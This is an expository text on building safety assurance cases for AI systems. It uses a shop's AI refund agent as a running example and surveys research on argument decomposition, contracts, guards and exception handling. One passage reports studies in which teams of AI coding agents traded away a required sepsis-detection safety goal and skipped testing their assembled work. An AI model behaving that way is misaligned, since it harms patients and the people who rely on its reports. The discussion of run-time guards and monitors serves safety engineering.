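Even an author who remembers this premise can put it in the wrong place. Diskin, Annable and colleagues (2019), in *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance*, examined the example case in the GSN standard and found the premise attached to the step that goes through the identified hazards one by one. That step covers only the hazards on the list, so it does not need the premise. The premise belongs to the step above, from the list to the safety of the whole system, which lacked it. The mistake appeared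 in the standard's first version, in 2011, and remained in the second. Wassyng, who worked with Diskin, concedes that the example was only meant to illustrate the symbols. But the diagram looks orderly despite the mistake, and it was in front of the standard's readers for years.

The condition on combinations gets harder to meet as the list of hazards grows. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a split over two hazards needs three branches: one for each hazard alone and one for both together. A further branch might be justified for a hazard that recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. Ten hazards can occur together in 1,013 different combinations of two or more, which is too many to write a subclaim for each. The usual solution is to make the last branch "everything else". This makes the split complete by definition, but someone then has to find evidence that covers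 everything the other branches leave out.

### As deductive as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby made deductive steps the rule so that every doubt about the reasoning would appear in an explicit claim, where a reviewer can find it.

In the split over replies, for example, the inductive step would be that if no single reply reveals an address, a conversation probably doesn't either. A reviewer might feel uneasy about "probably" without knowing what to challenge. To make the step deductive, the author has to add a sideclaim that nobody can piece an address together from several replies. The reviewer can then test the sideclaim by trying to do so in a chat. If the reviewer succeeds, the shop must change the agent, or the author must find a stronger sideclaim and evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect sideclaims to improve through this kind of challenge and response.

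A deductive assurance case can be treated as an approximation to a mathematical proof. Its premises are plausible instead of certain, so its conclusion is only plausible too. Weak confidence in a sideclaim also lowers confidence in the parent claim, however good the evidence for the subclaims.

Requiring the step from subclaims to claim to be deductive limits how authors can save effort on less risky systems. They may weaken a claim or accept less evidence for it. They may also drop a subclaim if a change of method has made it irrelevant. For example, if people inspect the code instead of using an analysis program, the case no longer needs to show that the program is sound. Dropping a subclaim just because it takes a lot of effort to support would make the step inductive again.

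Sideclaims need support too, and Bloomfield and Rushby complain that authors often provide it by inventing a small theory in the middle of a case, for instance about everything that could make a test campaign unsound. They would prefer specialists to develop such theories separately, so that others can review them once and reuse them in many cases. This seems right for testing procedures, which are similar across projects, but an author who needed a theory of what a particular language model reveals over several replies would struggle to find one.

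### The McMaster objection

Diskin, Maibaum and colleagues (2018), in *Assurance via model transformations and their hierarchical refinement*, think the trouble starts earlier, with what people mean by decomposition. They observe that elsewhere in engineering, people split a problem into pieces they can solve and then combine the solutions in a way they decided beforehand. People who draw GSN and CAE diagrams also split the problem, but they mix the breakdown of the system with the logic of the argument and leave out how data pass from one part to another.

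Their example is a cruise control that has to keep a car far enough behind the one in front to be able to stop. One control unit produces a signal that holds the driver's chosen speed. A second unit receives this signal and passes it on unchanged if the measured distance is at least the estimated braking distance plus a margin. Otherwise it sends a signal that slows the car. The parts must err in the safe direction: the distance sensor reads low, the speed sensor reads high, and the estimated braking distance is too long. So whenever the second unit lets the speed signal through,

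true distance > measured distance ≥ estimated braking distance + margin > true braking distance + margin

Each inequality comes from a requirement on a named part, and the chain of inequalities gives the safety requirement on the whole. The chain also depends on the order of the two units. If the speed-holding unit came second and could overrule the signal to slow down, both units could work correctly and the car could still crash. Diskin and colleagues therefore write the controller as W(ECU1, ECU2), where ECU1 and ECU2 are the units and W is the wiring between them. A GSN diagram with one goal for each unit could look the same for either order.

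Wassyng is blunter, saying that the arrows in GSN show decomposition, not an argument from premises, and that the explicit argument the notation was supposed to provide is missing. This goes too far, at least for current practice. SCSC's 2021 standard treats subgoals as sufficient for the goal above them, which is a logical relation. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some early readings of assurance cases were merely structural, but say that modern ones are logical. A CAE author could also put the order of the control units in a sideclaim. The inferences Diskin and colleagues write out for the cruise control are themselves deductive decompositions, with the wiring included in the description of the system.

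Assurance cases can also borrow existing rules for combining claims. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and *A Pattern to Argue the Compliance of System Safety Requirements Decomposition* (de Oliveira, Braga and colleagues, 2014) explains how the grades add up. A counts as 1 and D as 4, so two redundant components that share a D requirement may each need to meet only B, because 2 + 2 = 4. The addition is of little use if one fault can disable both components, and the paper's GSN pattern has an optional goal for showing that they are independent. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues) describes "contracts" for large cases made up of several modules. A contract records how the claims of one module support the arguments of another, but somebody still has to show that the support is sound.

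So the objection shows that a list of true subclaims can be insufficient even when no part is missing from it, because the same list may fit both a safe system and an unsafe one. It does not show that decomposition in assurance cases is unsound, but whoever writes the case has to supply the rule for putting the parts back together, and both notations allow a diagram that omits this rule.

The McMaster group has not removed the need for judgement either. Under its method, Workflow+, a system counts as acceptably safe if the manufacturer's safety process is well defined for similar systems and the manufacturer has carried it out well. That relies on experience with similar systems, of which there is little for a new kind of AI agent. Diskin and colleagues accept that any finite hazard analysis of something like a modern car may be incomplete, and that no proof can establish that its own assumptions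 fit the world. In 2019 Wassyng wrote that Workflow+ still lacked, among other things, an explicit demonstration that the system is safe. In *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments*, Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2026) say the field still needs a workable, systematic way to produce sound arguments.

The shop can fully meet the objection for part of the refund agent. The engineers who built the payment software can vouch for a sideclaim about how it applies the £200 cap, just as the designers of the cruise control can vouch for their wiring. Nobody has a comparable design for the model's decisions. Tests may show that the agent deals properly with faulty goods and with late returns, but no chain of inequalities extends those results to a faulty kettle that comes back late. The testers can vouch for the combinations they tried, and the supplier can vouch for how it trained the model, but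 this leaves open who can vouch for the sideclaim when nobody specified the behaviour.

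## Splitting a claim by subproperty or by component

Who can vouch for a sideclaim depends on what the author splits the claim over. A subproperty split keeps the subject and divides the property. To show that the refund agent has a property P, the author shows that the same agent has properties P₁ to Pₙ. A component split changes the subject. To show that the agent is safe, the author makes one claim about the language model, another about the order database and another about the payment software. If x is the whole agent, c₁ to cₙ are its parts and s is the sideclaim, the two steps are

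Subproperty split: s AND P₁(x) AND … AND Pₙ(x) IMPLIES P(x)

Component split: s AND Q₁(c₁) AND … AND Qₙ(cₙ) IMPLIES P(x)

Sometimes the subproperties together define the property being claimed. For example, "The agent decides refund requests correctly" means that it pays every customer who is entitled to a refund and pays nobody else. If both subclaims are true, the parent claim must be true, however the agent came to behave that way, so the step needs no sideclaim.

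More often, people believe that the subproperties add up to P, but P isn't defined that way. An author who splits "causes no unacceptable loss" into "keeps data confidential", "obeys its refund limit" and "answers accurately" is predicting that an agent with these properties won't cause unacceptable loss in some other way, and the prediction may be wrong. The firm could avoid the prediction by declaring that only leaked data, refunds above £200 and false answers count as unacceptable loss. The step would then be valid, but the claim would no longer be about the £10,000 a month that the firm wanted to protect.

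When a claim is split by component, the sideclaim can hardly ever be empty, because it has to describe how the parts fit together. The properties claimed for the parts also differ from the one claimed for the whole. Payment software only sends the amount it is given to the card it is given, so it cannot treat a customer fairly or unfairly by itself, and the claim about it has to be narrower than the claim about the whole agent.

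### How AMLAS refines a safety requirement

The University of York's method for components built with machine learning, AMLAS, keeps definition and prediction apart better than most informal arguments do. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. For each stage they supply a GSN template that developers fill in. The main line of argument runs like this:

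| Level | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it | One branch about developing the model, one about deploying it |
| Development | The model satisfies those requirements | The developers translated them validly into concrete requirements, and the model satisfies the concrete ones |
| Concrete requirements | The model satisfies all of them | Separate claims for performance, robustness and any other relevant type |
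| One requirement | The model satisfies it | Tests, mathematical proof or both, carried out independently of the developers |
| Deployment | The component still meets the system's requirements in operation | Integration tests, and a system design that detects and copes with the model's errors |

Side arguments about the training data and the learning process support the claims about the model. The template assumes that the component has the right requirements from the wider system, and leaves that system's safety case to justify the assumption.

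In the example that Hawkins and colleagues follow through the stages, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The developers turn this into a requirement that the boxes the detector draws around people be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit. Performance requirements include finding people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and placing them within 5 pixels of their true position. Under the robustness requirements, the detector must do this across the whole expected range of lighting and for people in any pose.

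Performance and robustness are different properties. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of image classifiers in which the classifier that performed best depended on how thick the haze in the images was.

Dividing the concrete requirements by type is harmless, because the parent claim covers only the listed requirements. The risk lies in predicting that meeting them will give the car what it needs. AMLAS rightly makes this prediction a separate claim, which developers support by expert review or by simulating a system that meets the listed requirements, but the evidence for it is likely to be thin. Hawkins and colleagues concede that in an open environment even a credible set of concrete requirements is very hard to write, let alone a complete one, a difficulty they too attribute to the semantic gap.

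An accuracy of 0.93 also means that 7 in every 100 results are wrong, so the rest of the car has to tolerate those errors. One suggested method is to use the majority result from several consecutive camera frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a majority of five frames would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. But if the detector misses someone because of a dark coat, it may well miss the same person in all five frames, and then the vote doesn't help. The claim about the component is the same in both cases, so only a sideclaim about how its errors cluster can distinguish them.

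AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and it assumes access to the training. The shop has no such access, so it could write the parts on requirements, verification and deployment but not those on data and learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and reward, but it does not resolve a dependency between the data and learning branches. The reward belongs to the learning stage, yet it influences which situations the system explores and therefore what data it learns from, so the two branches can no longer be argued separately.

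### The levels of the BIG argument

York's BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") places AMLAS inside a larger structure. An ethics argument sits at the top. Its main claim is that the people affected fairly share the benefits, remaining risks and limits on their autonomy. One or more system arguments support it. Each starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, inside and outside its defined operating context, and then addresses the system's hazards.

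The level below the system contains arguments about models. A model built for one purpose gets an AMLAS argument. For a general-purpose model, the claim is that its capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. The author argues for each capability either that it cannot cause such outcomes or that controls reduce the risk enough. Habli and colleagues allow the purpose-specific argument to build on the general one. For the refund agent, the supplier could write the argument about the general-purpose model, and the shop could write the one about what the model does with order records and refunds.

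The ethics level is split by subproperty. One branch contains separate arguments that the system brings benefits, does no unjustified harm and does not unduly restrict anyone's autonomy. Another considers these together. It must justify the trade-offs and show that no group carries risk without benefit and that deployment does not entrench existing inequalities. This joint branch is needed because a hospital system could pass every separate test while all its benefits went to one group of patients and all its risks to another. It is also harder to complete, and according to the paper, there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

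The step from system to model is a component split, and Habli and colleagues give an example in which it led to changes in the model. A system trained by reinforcement learning recommended drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Its developers added a penalty for such changes to the training objective, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it, which cut the figure to 8%. They could do this because clinicians already knew the danger and could express it as a number. The new rate is still more than double the clinicians' rate, and it doesn't show whether the doses themselves were right.

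### A loss that breaks no subclaim

The refund agent can satisfy all three of its subproperties and still cause a loss. Suppose a customer's new £150 coffee machine is faulty. On Monday the agent truthfully tells her that she can have either a replacement or a refund, and that the warehouse will send a replacement if she forwards this message. On Tuesday she asks for the refund, and the agent pays her £150. On Wednesday she forwards Monday's message, and the warehouse sends a new machine.

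The agent did not reveal anyone's data, stayed under £200 and said nothing false. If 70 customers do the same in a month, the firm loses £10,500, which is over its limit.

The condition about combinations failed, because the answer and the refund were each harmless and the loss required both. The words keep their meaning throughout. A reviewer might suspect a gap in coverage, because no subclaim is about who deserves a refund, but adding "the agent refunds only customers who are entitled to it" would not help, since she was entitled to the refund on Tuesday.

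The fix is to add a claim about orders, such as "no order receives both a refund and a replacement". Ordinary software can enforce this by checking for a refund before the warehouse sends anything. The fix was easy once somebody had thought of the coffee machine, but nothing in the original three subproperties would have led an author to think of it.

### Contracts between components

For components, engineers have a more systematic way of stating what each part needs from the others, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part gets a contract (A, G), under which its outputs meet the guarantee G if its inputs meet the assumption A. Suppose one part feeds another. If the first part's guarantee implies the second part's assumption, then

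A₁ IMPLIES G₁, G₁ IMPLIES A₂, and A₂ IMPLIES G₂, so A₁ IMPLIES G₂

and nobody has had to analyse the two parts together. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives a general rule for combining the contracts (A, G) and (A′, G′):

- New assumption: (A AND A′) OR (A AND NOT G) OR (A′ AND NOT G′)
- New guarantee: (G OR NOT A) AND (G′ OR NOT A′)

The whole must meet both contracts, and its surroundings must ensure that both assumptions hold whenever both parts meet their contracts. The surroundings therefore need not supply anything that one part already guarantees to the other.

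The refund agent's payment software has a simple contract for the £200 cap. It assumes only that it receives an order number and an amount, and it guarantees that no refund exceeds the cap. Getting the money to the right person is harder, because the software can guarantee payment to the card used for an order only on the assumption that the model has passed on the right order number, which depends on what somebody types into the chat.

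In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write contracts for language-model agents in terms of their tool calls, the requests by which an agent acts on other software. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. Their checking program distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee, so the operator would know whether to repair the policy service or the agent. A contract can also cover a whole session, for example by requiring approval before a refund or limiting the number of calls. However, a program must be able to test every condition, which rules out conditions such as "the answer is not misleading". Xiao and colleagues describe their work as only a first step towards combining the contracts of several agents.

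Language models seldom guarantee anything outright, so other authors use probabilities. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks for an agent such as a care robot. The layers check that the agent's plan fits the user's wishes and the rules, that the agent is approved to act in its surroundings, and that its movements are physically safe. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97, even if the failures are related. At 0.6 each, the sum is negative and gives no useful lower bound. Bensalem and colleagues leave open how to estimate the probabilities from an agent's runs, which are not independent samples, and how to extend the scheme to several agents.

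A contract can also hold with high probability because its assumption is usually false. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, counts a run as satisfying a contract if the assumption A is false or the guarantee G is true. Suppose A is that the order records are up to date, which is true in only 10% of chats, and the model fails in half of those. The contract then holds in 95% of chats. An assurance case that quotes the 95% should therefore also state how often the assumption holds.

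### When nobody can state the assumption

A contract is useful only if somebody can write down its assumption and check whether it holds. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that developers trained and tested for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. For the refund agent, the assumption would be that customers write messages like the ones in the tests, which no sensor can measure directly. Statistical checks can compare new inputs with old ones, as the York guidance suggests, and might well flag a message in an unexpected language, but they may miss a dishonest request in ordinary words because it can look just like an honest one.

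If the author drops the assumption, the model has to behave well for every possible message, which no set of tests can show. Assuming "reasonable messages" is no better, because the guarantee might be true without anyone knowing when it applies.

Changing the design is often more useful. If customers pick their order and the reason for the refund from menus, the shop can list everything that reaches the refund decision, but the agent becomes less helpful to anyone whose reason is not on the menu. If the shop keeps free text, it has to stop splitting the claim by component at that point and test the assembled agent.

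### Rules for combining assertions about AI parts

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, warns auditors about the same problem. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists errors that emerge from the way components combine alongside errors in the components themselves. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, tries to automate the combining. In Zhao's Composable Assurance Framework, developers attach machine-readable assertions to every dataset, model and tool. An assertion records a property, a description, a metric, a value, a link to the evidence and the context in which the value applies. Software then works out assertions for the whole system by three kinds of rule:

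- Propagation carries an assertion through a change. If a chatbot has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95 and its developer adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80, the new value is (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.
- Aggregation combines parts that work side by side. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, the pair gets the lower score, 0.6.
- Dependency makes one property rest on others. The chatbot counts as truthful if its documents are accurate and its search finds the right ones.

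The software can recalculate all this whenever a part changes, which is an advantage over a written case that nobody updates. But every rule is a sideclaim, and each of these three can fail.

The weighted average is correct for the collection of documents, but if half of all questions concern the 2,000 new ones, the documents behind the answers have an average accuracy of only 0.875. The minimum, which Zhao offers as a conservative rule, is not a lower bound. Suppose three models each resist 60% of attacks. All three might resist the same 40%, and each remaining attack might fail against exactly one model. A majority vote would then resist only 40% of attacks, while the rule gives 60%.

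The dependency rule has a logical fault. Under Zhao's formula, if the chatbot is truthful, then its documents and search have passed their checks. The deployment test in effect relies on the converse, that passing these checks is enough for truthfulness, but a chatbot could find the right document and still misreport it.

In the same worked example, the deployed chatbot's factual error rate later rises from 2% to 5% even though no component has changed, probably because users have moved on to topics that its documents cover poorly. An assumption about what users would ask has failed, and none of the example's assertions contains it. Monitoring detects the rise and the system automatically reverts to the previous version, which may do no better if the change in questions is the cause.

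Zhao accepts that some properties are hard to measure and suggests that experts sign off on those. The same experts could usefully sign off on the combination rules too.

### Groups of agents

Developers increasingly build systems out of several agents, each running on a model that its maker has trained and tested for safety. That training and testing does not establish that the group is safe. Two studies from late 2026 compared groups with single agents.

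In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They tested five Anthropic models and ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of those, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would have cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

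The teams gave up far more safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that had to weigh page views against misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore cannot measure the gap on one task and use it as the safety margin for another.

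To find out why, the researchers had a language model label the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 points more sepsis cases than teams' programs. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. In the recommender task, the adjustment accounted for only 16% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, but they caution that the adjustment does not prove cause, because they observed the behaviours without controlling them.

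Here the split by component went wrong in the work itself. Each coder could do one module well while nobody took charge of whether the assembled program caught sepsis. Reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did a group chat. Compared with the ordinary team, the share of cases caught rose by 26 points when one coder was made safety lead with authority to change any file, by 15 when the manager wrote a safety specification, and by 32 with both, slightly more than the single agent's advantage. In the recommender task, using both recovered about 8 of the 12 points that separated teams from single agents. All the models came from one company, so other models may behave differently.

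*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator serving everybody with teams of agents that do not share a goal. Each agent in a team serves a different person, and all of them draw on the same limited resource. The comparison covers 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the paper's four settings, with agents that can message each other.

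| Shared resource | What counts as success | Coordinator | Team | Team with the most effective added measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator for 4 or 8 users, with a lead who ranks jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code | Value of the release, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 97%, with a lead, a stated priority order and an instruction to drop the last item |
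| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 95%, with stricter booking instructions |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants put together a shared food order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. In 94–99% of the completed episodes, either another agent had sent the request to the agent placing the order, or that agent served the user who made it. But the request was in that agent's working context when it placed the order in only 47–67% of them.

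In contract terms, the sender guaranteed that a message was sent, but a good order depended on the message being read. Each agent could have passed a test of its own part. Paliskara and colleagues tested a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout while messages were unread. When they reran failed episodes, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time with this rule and 46% with no change. Letting only a lead check out made almost no difference, at 47%, presumably because a lead can overlook an unread message as easily as any other agent.

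Neither study shows that safe parts usually make an unsafe whole. Some of the lower scores in *Worse Together* reflect wasted budget, not harm, and its coordinators had an advantage because they received every request directly. With the right addition, teams matched or beat the single agent in several settings, though not on average in the recommender task, nor in the largest groups sharing a computing budget. The right addition varied by setting, and the researchers had to run whole teams to find it.

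Even exact knowledge of how each agent behaves may not be enough to predict how a group of them will behave. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two services that could together complete eight jobs. Before choosing, the agents in a group received either the same number or nine different ones. With two of the models, individual agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly. If each agent picks a service two-thirds of the time, six of the nine may pick it every time, or all nine may pick it two-thirds of the time and none the rest. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a similar effect among agents choosing routes, and therefore recommends testing populations of agents.

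The refund agent is already such a population, since every open chat runs a copy of the same model with the same prompt. The earlier estimate that wrong refunds cost at most £6,000 a month was based on an error rate of at most 1%. But a misleading sentence in the shared prompt could make every copy accept the same false excuse, and 60 people who heard about it could take £12,000 in an afternoon. Testing one chat at a time will not show how likely that is, so the case needs a claim about all the chats together, such as that the payment software stops refunds once the day's total reaches a set amount.

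## Splitting a claim by exception conditions

A daily stop on refunds protects the firm, but it means the shop can no longer claim that the agent pays every valid refund at once. When the total reaches the limit, the agent pays nobody until a member of staff has looked at the day's payments. An accurate claim would be that the agent pays valid refunds at once except on days when the total has reached the limit. Customers keep writing in on those days, so the author also has to argue that neither they nor the firm come to harm while refunds are stopped.

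To support a claim of the form "P holds except when E", an author needs three subclaims:

- P holds whenever E is absent.
- The system recognises E when it occurs, early enough to do something about it.
- Once the system has recognised E, it avoids harm.

Disputed card payments are a good example. If a customer asks the bank to take a payment back from the shop and the agent also refunds the order, the customer gets the money twice. Let P be "the agent pays valid refunds at once, and nobody gets their money back twice", and let E be "the customer has disputed the payment with the bank". The bank notifies the shop of each dispute, and the payment software then blocks refunds on that order and passes the refund request to staff.

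With R for "the software recognises the dispute in time" and S for "nobody gets their money back twice", the step is

((NOT E IMPLIES P) AND (E IMPLIES R) AND (R IMPLIES S) AND (P IMPLIES S)) IMPLIES S

The premise that P implies S is a sideclaim, and here it is true by definition. A customer either has disputed the payment or has not, so the branches cover every case and the author needs no separate argument for coverage. Few other splits have this advantage. But the conclusion is S, which is weaker than P because, under S, a customer with a disputed payment may wait a week for an answer.

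The difficulty is now in defining E. A dispute begins when the customer contacts the bank, but the software cannot detect it until the notice arrives, perhaps two days later. The author could make the second subclaim true by redefining E as "the shop has received a notice". But the first subclaim would then also cover customers whose notices are still on the way, and it is false for them.

False alarms cause a different problem. If a bank quotes the wrong order number, the software blocks an undisputed refund, and P fails for a customer who should have had the money at once. The block is a guard, a separate and usually simpler mechanism that checks an AI component at run time and can stop or replace its output. Adding a guard means checking the first subclaim again.

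### Published versions of the pattern

The pattern has no standard name. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) uses the five CAE building blocks, none of which is specific to exceptions, but its template for a safety monitor, written for Britain's defence science laboratory, has the same three parts. The first claim is that a machine-learning sensor has a property P, the second that guards detect when the system may be leaving its permitted "operational envelope", and the third that a recovery action brings it back. The hard reasoning is in the sideclaim, which has to justify that the sensor, guards and recovery action together give the whole system the property it needs.

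The template allows for three kinds of guard:

| Guard | What it monitors | Possible version for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Conditions in which the AI component is known to perform badly | Is the order database online and up to date? |
| Health | Signs of trouble inside the AI component | Does the decision change if software rewords the customer's message slightly? |
| Behaviour | Outputs that break a stated limit | Is the refund above £200? |

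Both kinds of guard miss some errors. For the health guard, Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method that alters the input features that matter most to a prediction and counts how often the prediction stays the same. This can warn of an unstable prediction, but a stable prediction proves little about the surroundings because a model may give the same wrong answer to many similar unfamiliar inputs. A behaviour guard misses errors within its limit, so the refund cap would not stop a £150 refund to the wrong person.

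The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the claim that a whole system is sufficiently safe into one claim about operation inside its defined context and another about operation outside it. The second claim covers both planned handovers to a human operator and unplanned excursions. To support it, developers have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and follows a strategy that minimises risk while outside it.

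The crossings are a useful addition to the three subclaims. For example, a notice of dispute may arrive after the agent has approved a refund but before the money has left, and the author needs to know whether the software acts on the notice or the approval.

### Operating domains and micro-domains

Authors often state E indirectly, by describing the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. For a car, these might include the types of road, the speeds and the weather. E is then everything outside the domain. According to *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023), a system may leave its domain because of unpredicted events or its own failures, and a highly autonomous system has to recognise this and handle it safely.

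An exception for conditions outside the operating domain can miss much of what the AI component handles badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned that sign because few training images contained it. The model may also have failed to learn another European sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. An exception for driving outside Europe covers only the Chinese sign. If the car is designed to drive anywhere, the domain is the whole world and the exception never applies, even though the model still has gaps in what it has learned.

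The author could instead define E as "the input is unlike the training data", and many methods exist for detecting such inputs. This condition is closer to the real weakness but harder to recognise. Hodge and colleagues report that the hardest inputs to detect are those that look like familiar ones but mean something else. Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may become very uncertain under a black one, though ceiling colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe" and then treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety.

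Engineers can also make a domain very small to suit a guard. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. In this micro-domain ("µODD"), a radar and the physics of braking are enough to decide when to stop, so engineers can give strong assurance for an emergency brake that covers only this case. A car could carry several such guards, with a selector that switches on the right one.

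A micro-domain for the refund agent might be "orders for a single item, paid with one card and returned unopened within 30 days". For these orders, ordinary software can calculate the correct refund from the order record and the warehouse's scan of the parcel, and block the agent from paying any other amount. The faulty kettle is outside this micro-domain, so the shop needs another guard or a person to handle it.

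### Exceptions and defeaters

Exception conditions are easy to confuse with defeaters because people introduce both with "unless". An exception concerns the system's circumstances, as in "unless the customer has disputed the payment", whereas a defeater concerns the argument, as in "unless the shop tested the block on an old version of the payment software". Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish defeaters that give a reason to believe the opposite of a claim from those that only give a reason to doubt it. Neither kind has to correspond to anything that happens while the system is running.

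The author answers a defeater while writing or revising the case, but the running system has to deal with an exception every time it occurs. Customers, for example, will go on disputing payments however good the case is. Some authors build confidence mainly by removing defeaters one at a time, an approach called eliminative argument.

A defeater may lead to a new exception. Suppose a reviewer objects that some banks send their notices late, which is a defeater for the claim that the software recognises disputes in time. The author might respond by limiting P to cards whose banks report disputes immediately and sending all other refunds to staff. The software can check this exception on each request. This does not work for every doubt. "The agent is safe except when our tests were unrepresentative" has the form of an exception, but no software could recognise that condition during a chat.

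### How much harm unrecognised exceptions cause

Suppose that 1% of refund requests are for orders with a disputed payment. The software recognises 95% of these and makes them safe. In the other 5%, the notice has not arrived, and the customer gets the money twice in 10% of cases. (The agent often picks up something in the chat, such as a mention of the bank, and asks a member of staff.) On undisputed orders, double payments still happen once in 100,000 requests for other reasons. The probability of a double payment per request is then

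0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.00005 + 0.0000099 ≈ 0.00006

or about 6 in 100,000.

The unrecognised disputes account for 5 of the 6, although they make up only one request in 2,000. An author who keeps gathering evidence about ordinary requests is therefore working on the smaller term in the total. If the shop made ordinary requests ten times safer, the total would fall only to about 5.1 in 100,000. Raising the recognition rate from 95% to 99% would cut the total to about 2 in 100,000.

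If disputes rise to 3% of requests, the first term becomes 15 in 100,000 and the total about 16, even though the agent, the guard and their error rates have not changed. The shop does not control how often customers go to their banks, so the case needs an explicit assumption about how common the exception is, and somebody has to keep checking it.

The figure of 16 is probably too low, because it assumes that the software recognises the new disputes as reliably as the old ones. If the rise comes from a popular video that tells people to contact the bank and the shop on the same afternoon, far more of the notices will arrive too late. If the software recognises only half of the extra disputes, they add 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 100 in 100,000, and the total is about 106. Exceptions that become common because people have found a gap will tend to be ones that the guard misses.

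The third subclaim also depends on how many requests staff receive. For every 100,000 requests, they receive 950 recognised disputes if the dispute rate is 1%, and 2,850 if it is 3%. A team that handles 950 carefully may start approving refunds without checking them when it receives 2,850. If the software also blocks 2% of undisputed requests, staff receive another 1,980 at the 1% dispute rate, and about two in three of the requests they see are false alarms. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and lead its operators to distrust it.

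The response meant to be safe must actually be safe. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* conclude that a simple stop was not always the safest way for robotaxis in San Francisco to fail. The city reported dozens of incidents in which the cars got in the way of emergency services.

### The argument for resting the case on guards

Since so much depends on the guard, it is fair to ask why the shop should not put its effort into a better agent. In the 2025 revision of their report on dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby give a general argument for relying on guards. It has five steps:

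1. Some harms must be so rare that only very high confidence will do. The critical failure rate for an airliner must be no worse than about one in a billion flight hours, and the public may well demand something similar of self-driving cars.
2. Testing alone cannot give that confidence, because it would take about a billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 115,000 years for a single copy.
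3. The confidence must therefore come largely from understanding how the system works, well enough to believe that its critical parts contain few faults or none.
4. Nobody understands learned components that well, because developers arrive at their inner workings by experiment.
5. The case should therefore place as little trust as possible in learned components and rest on guards that engineers can design and verify in the conventional way.

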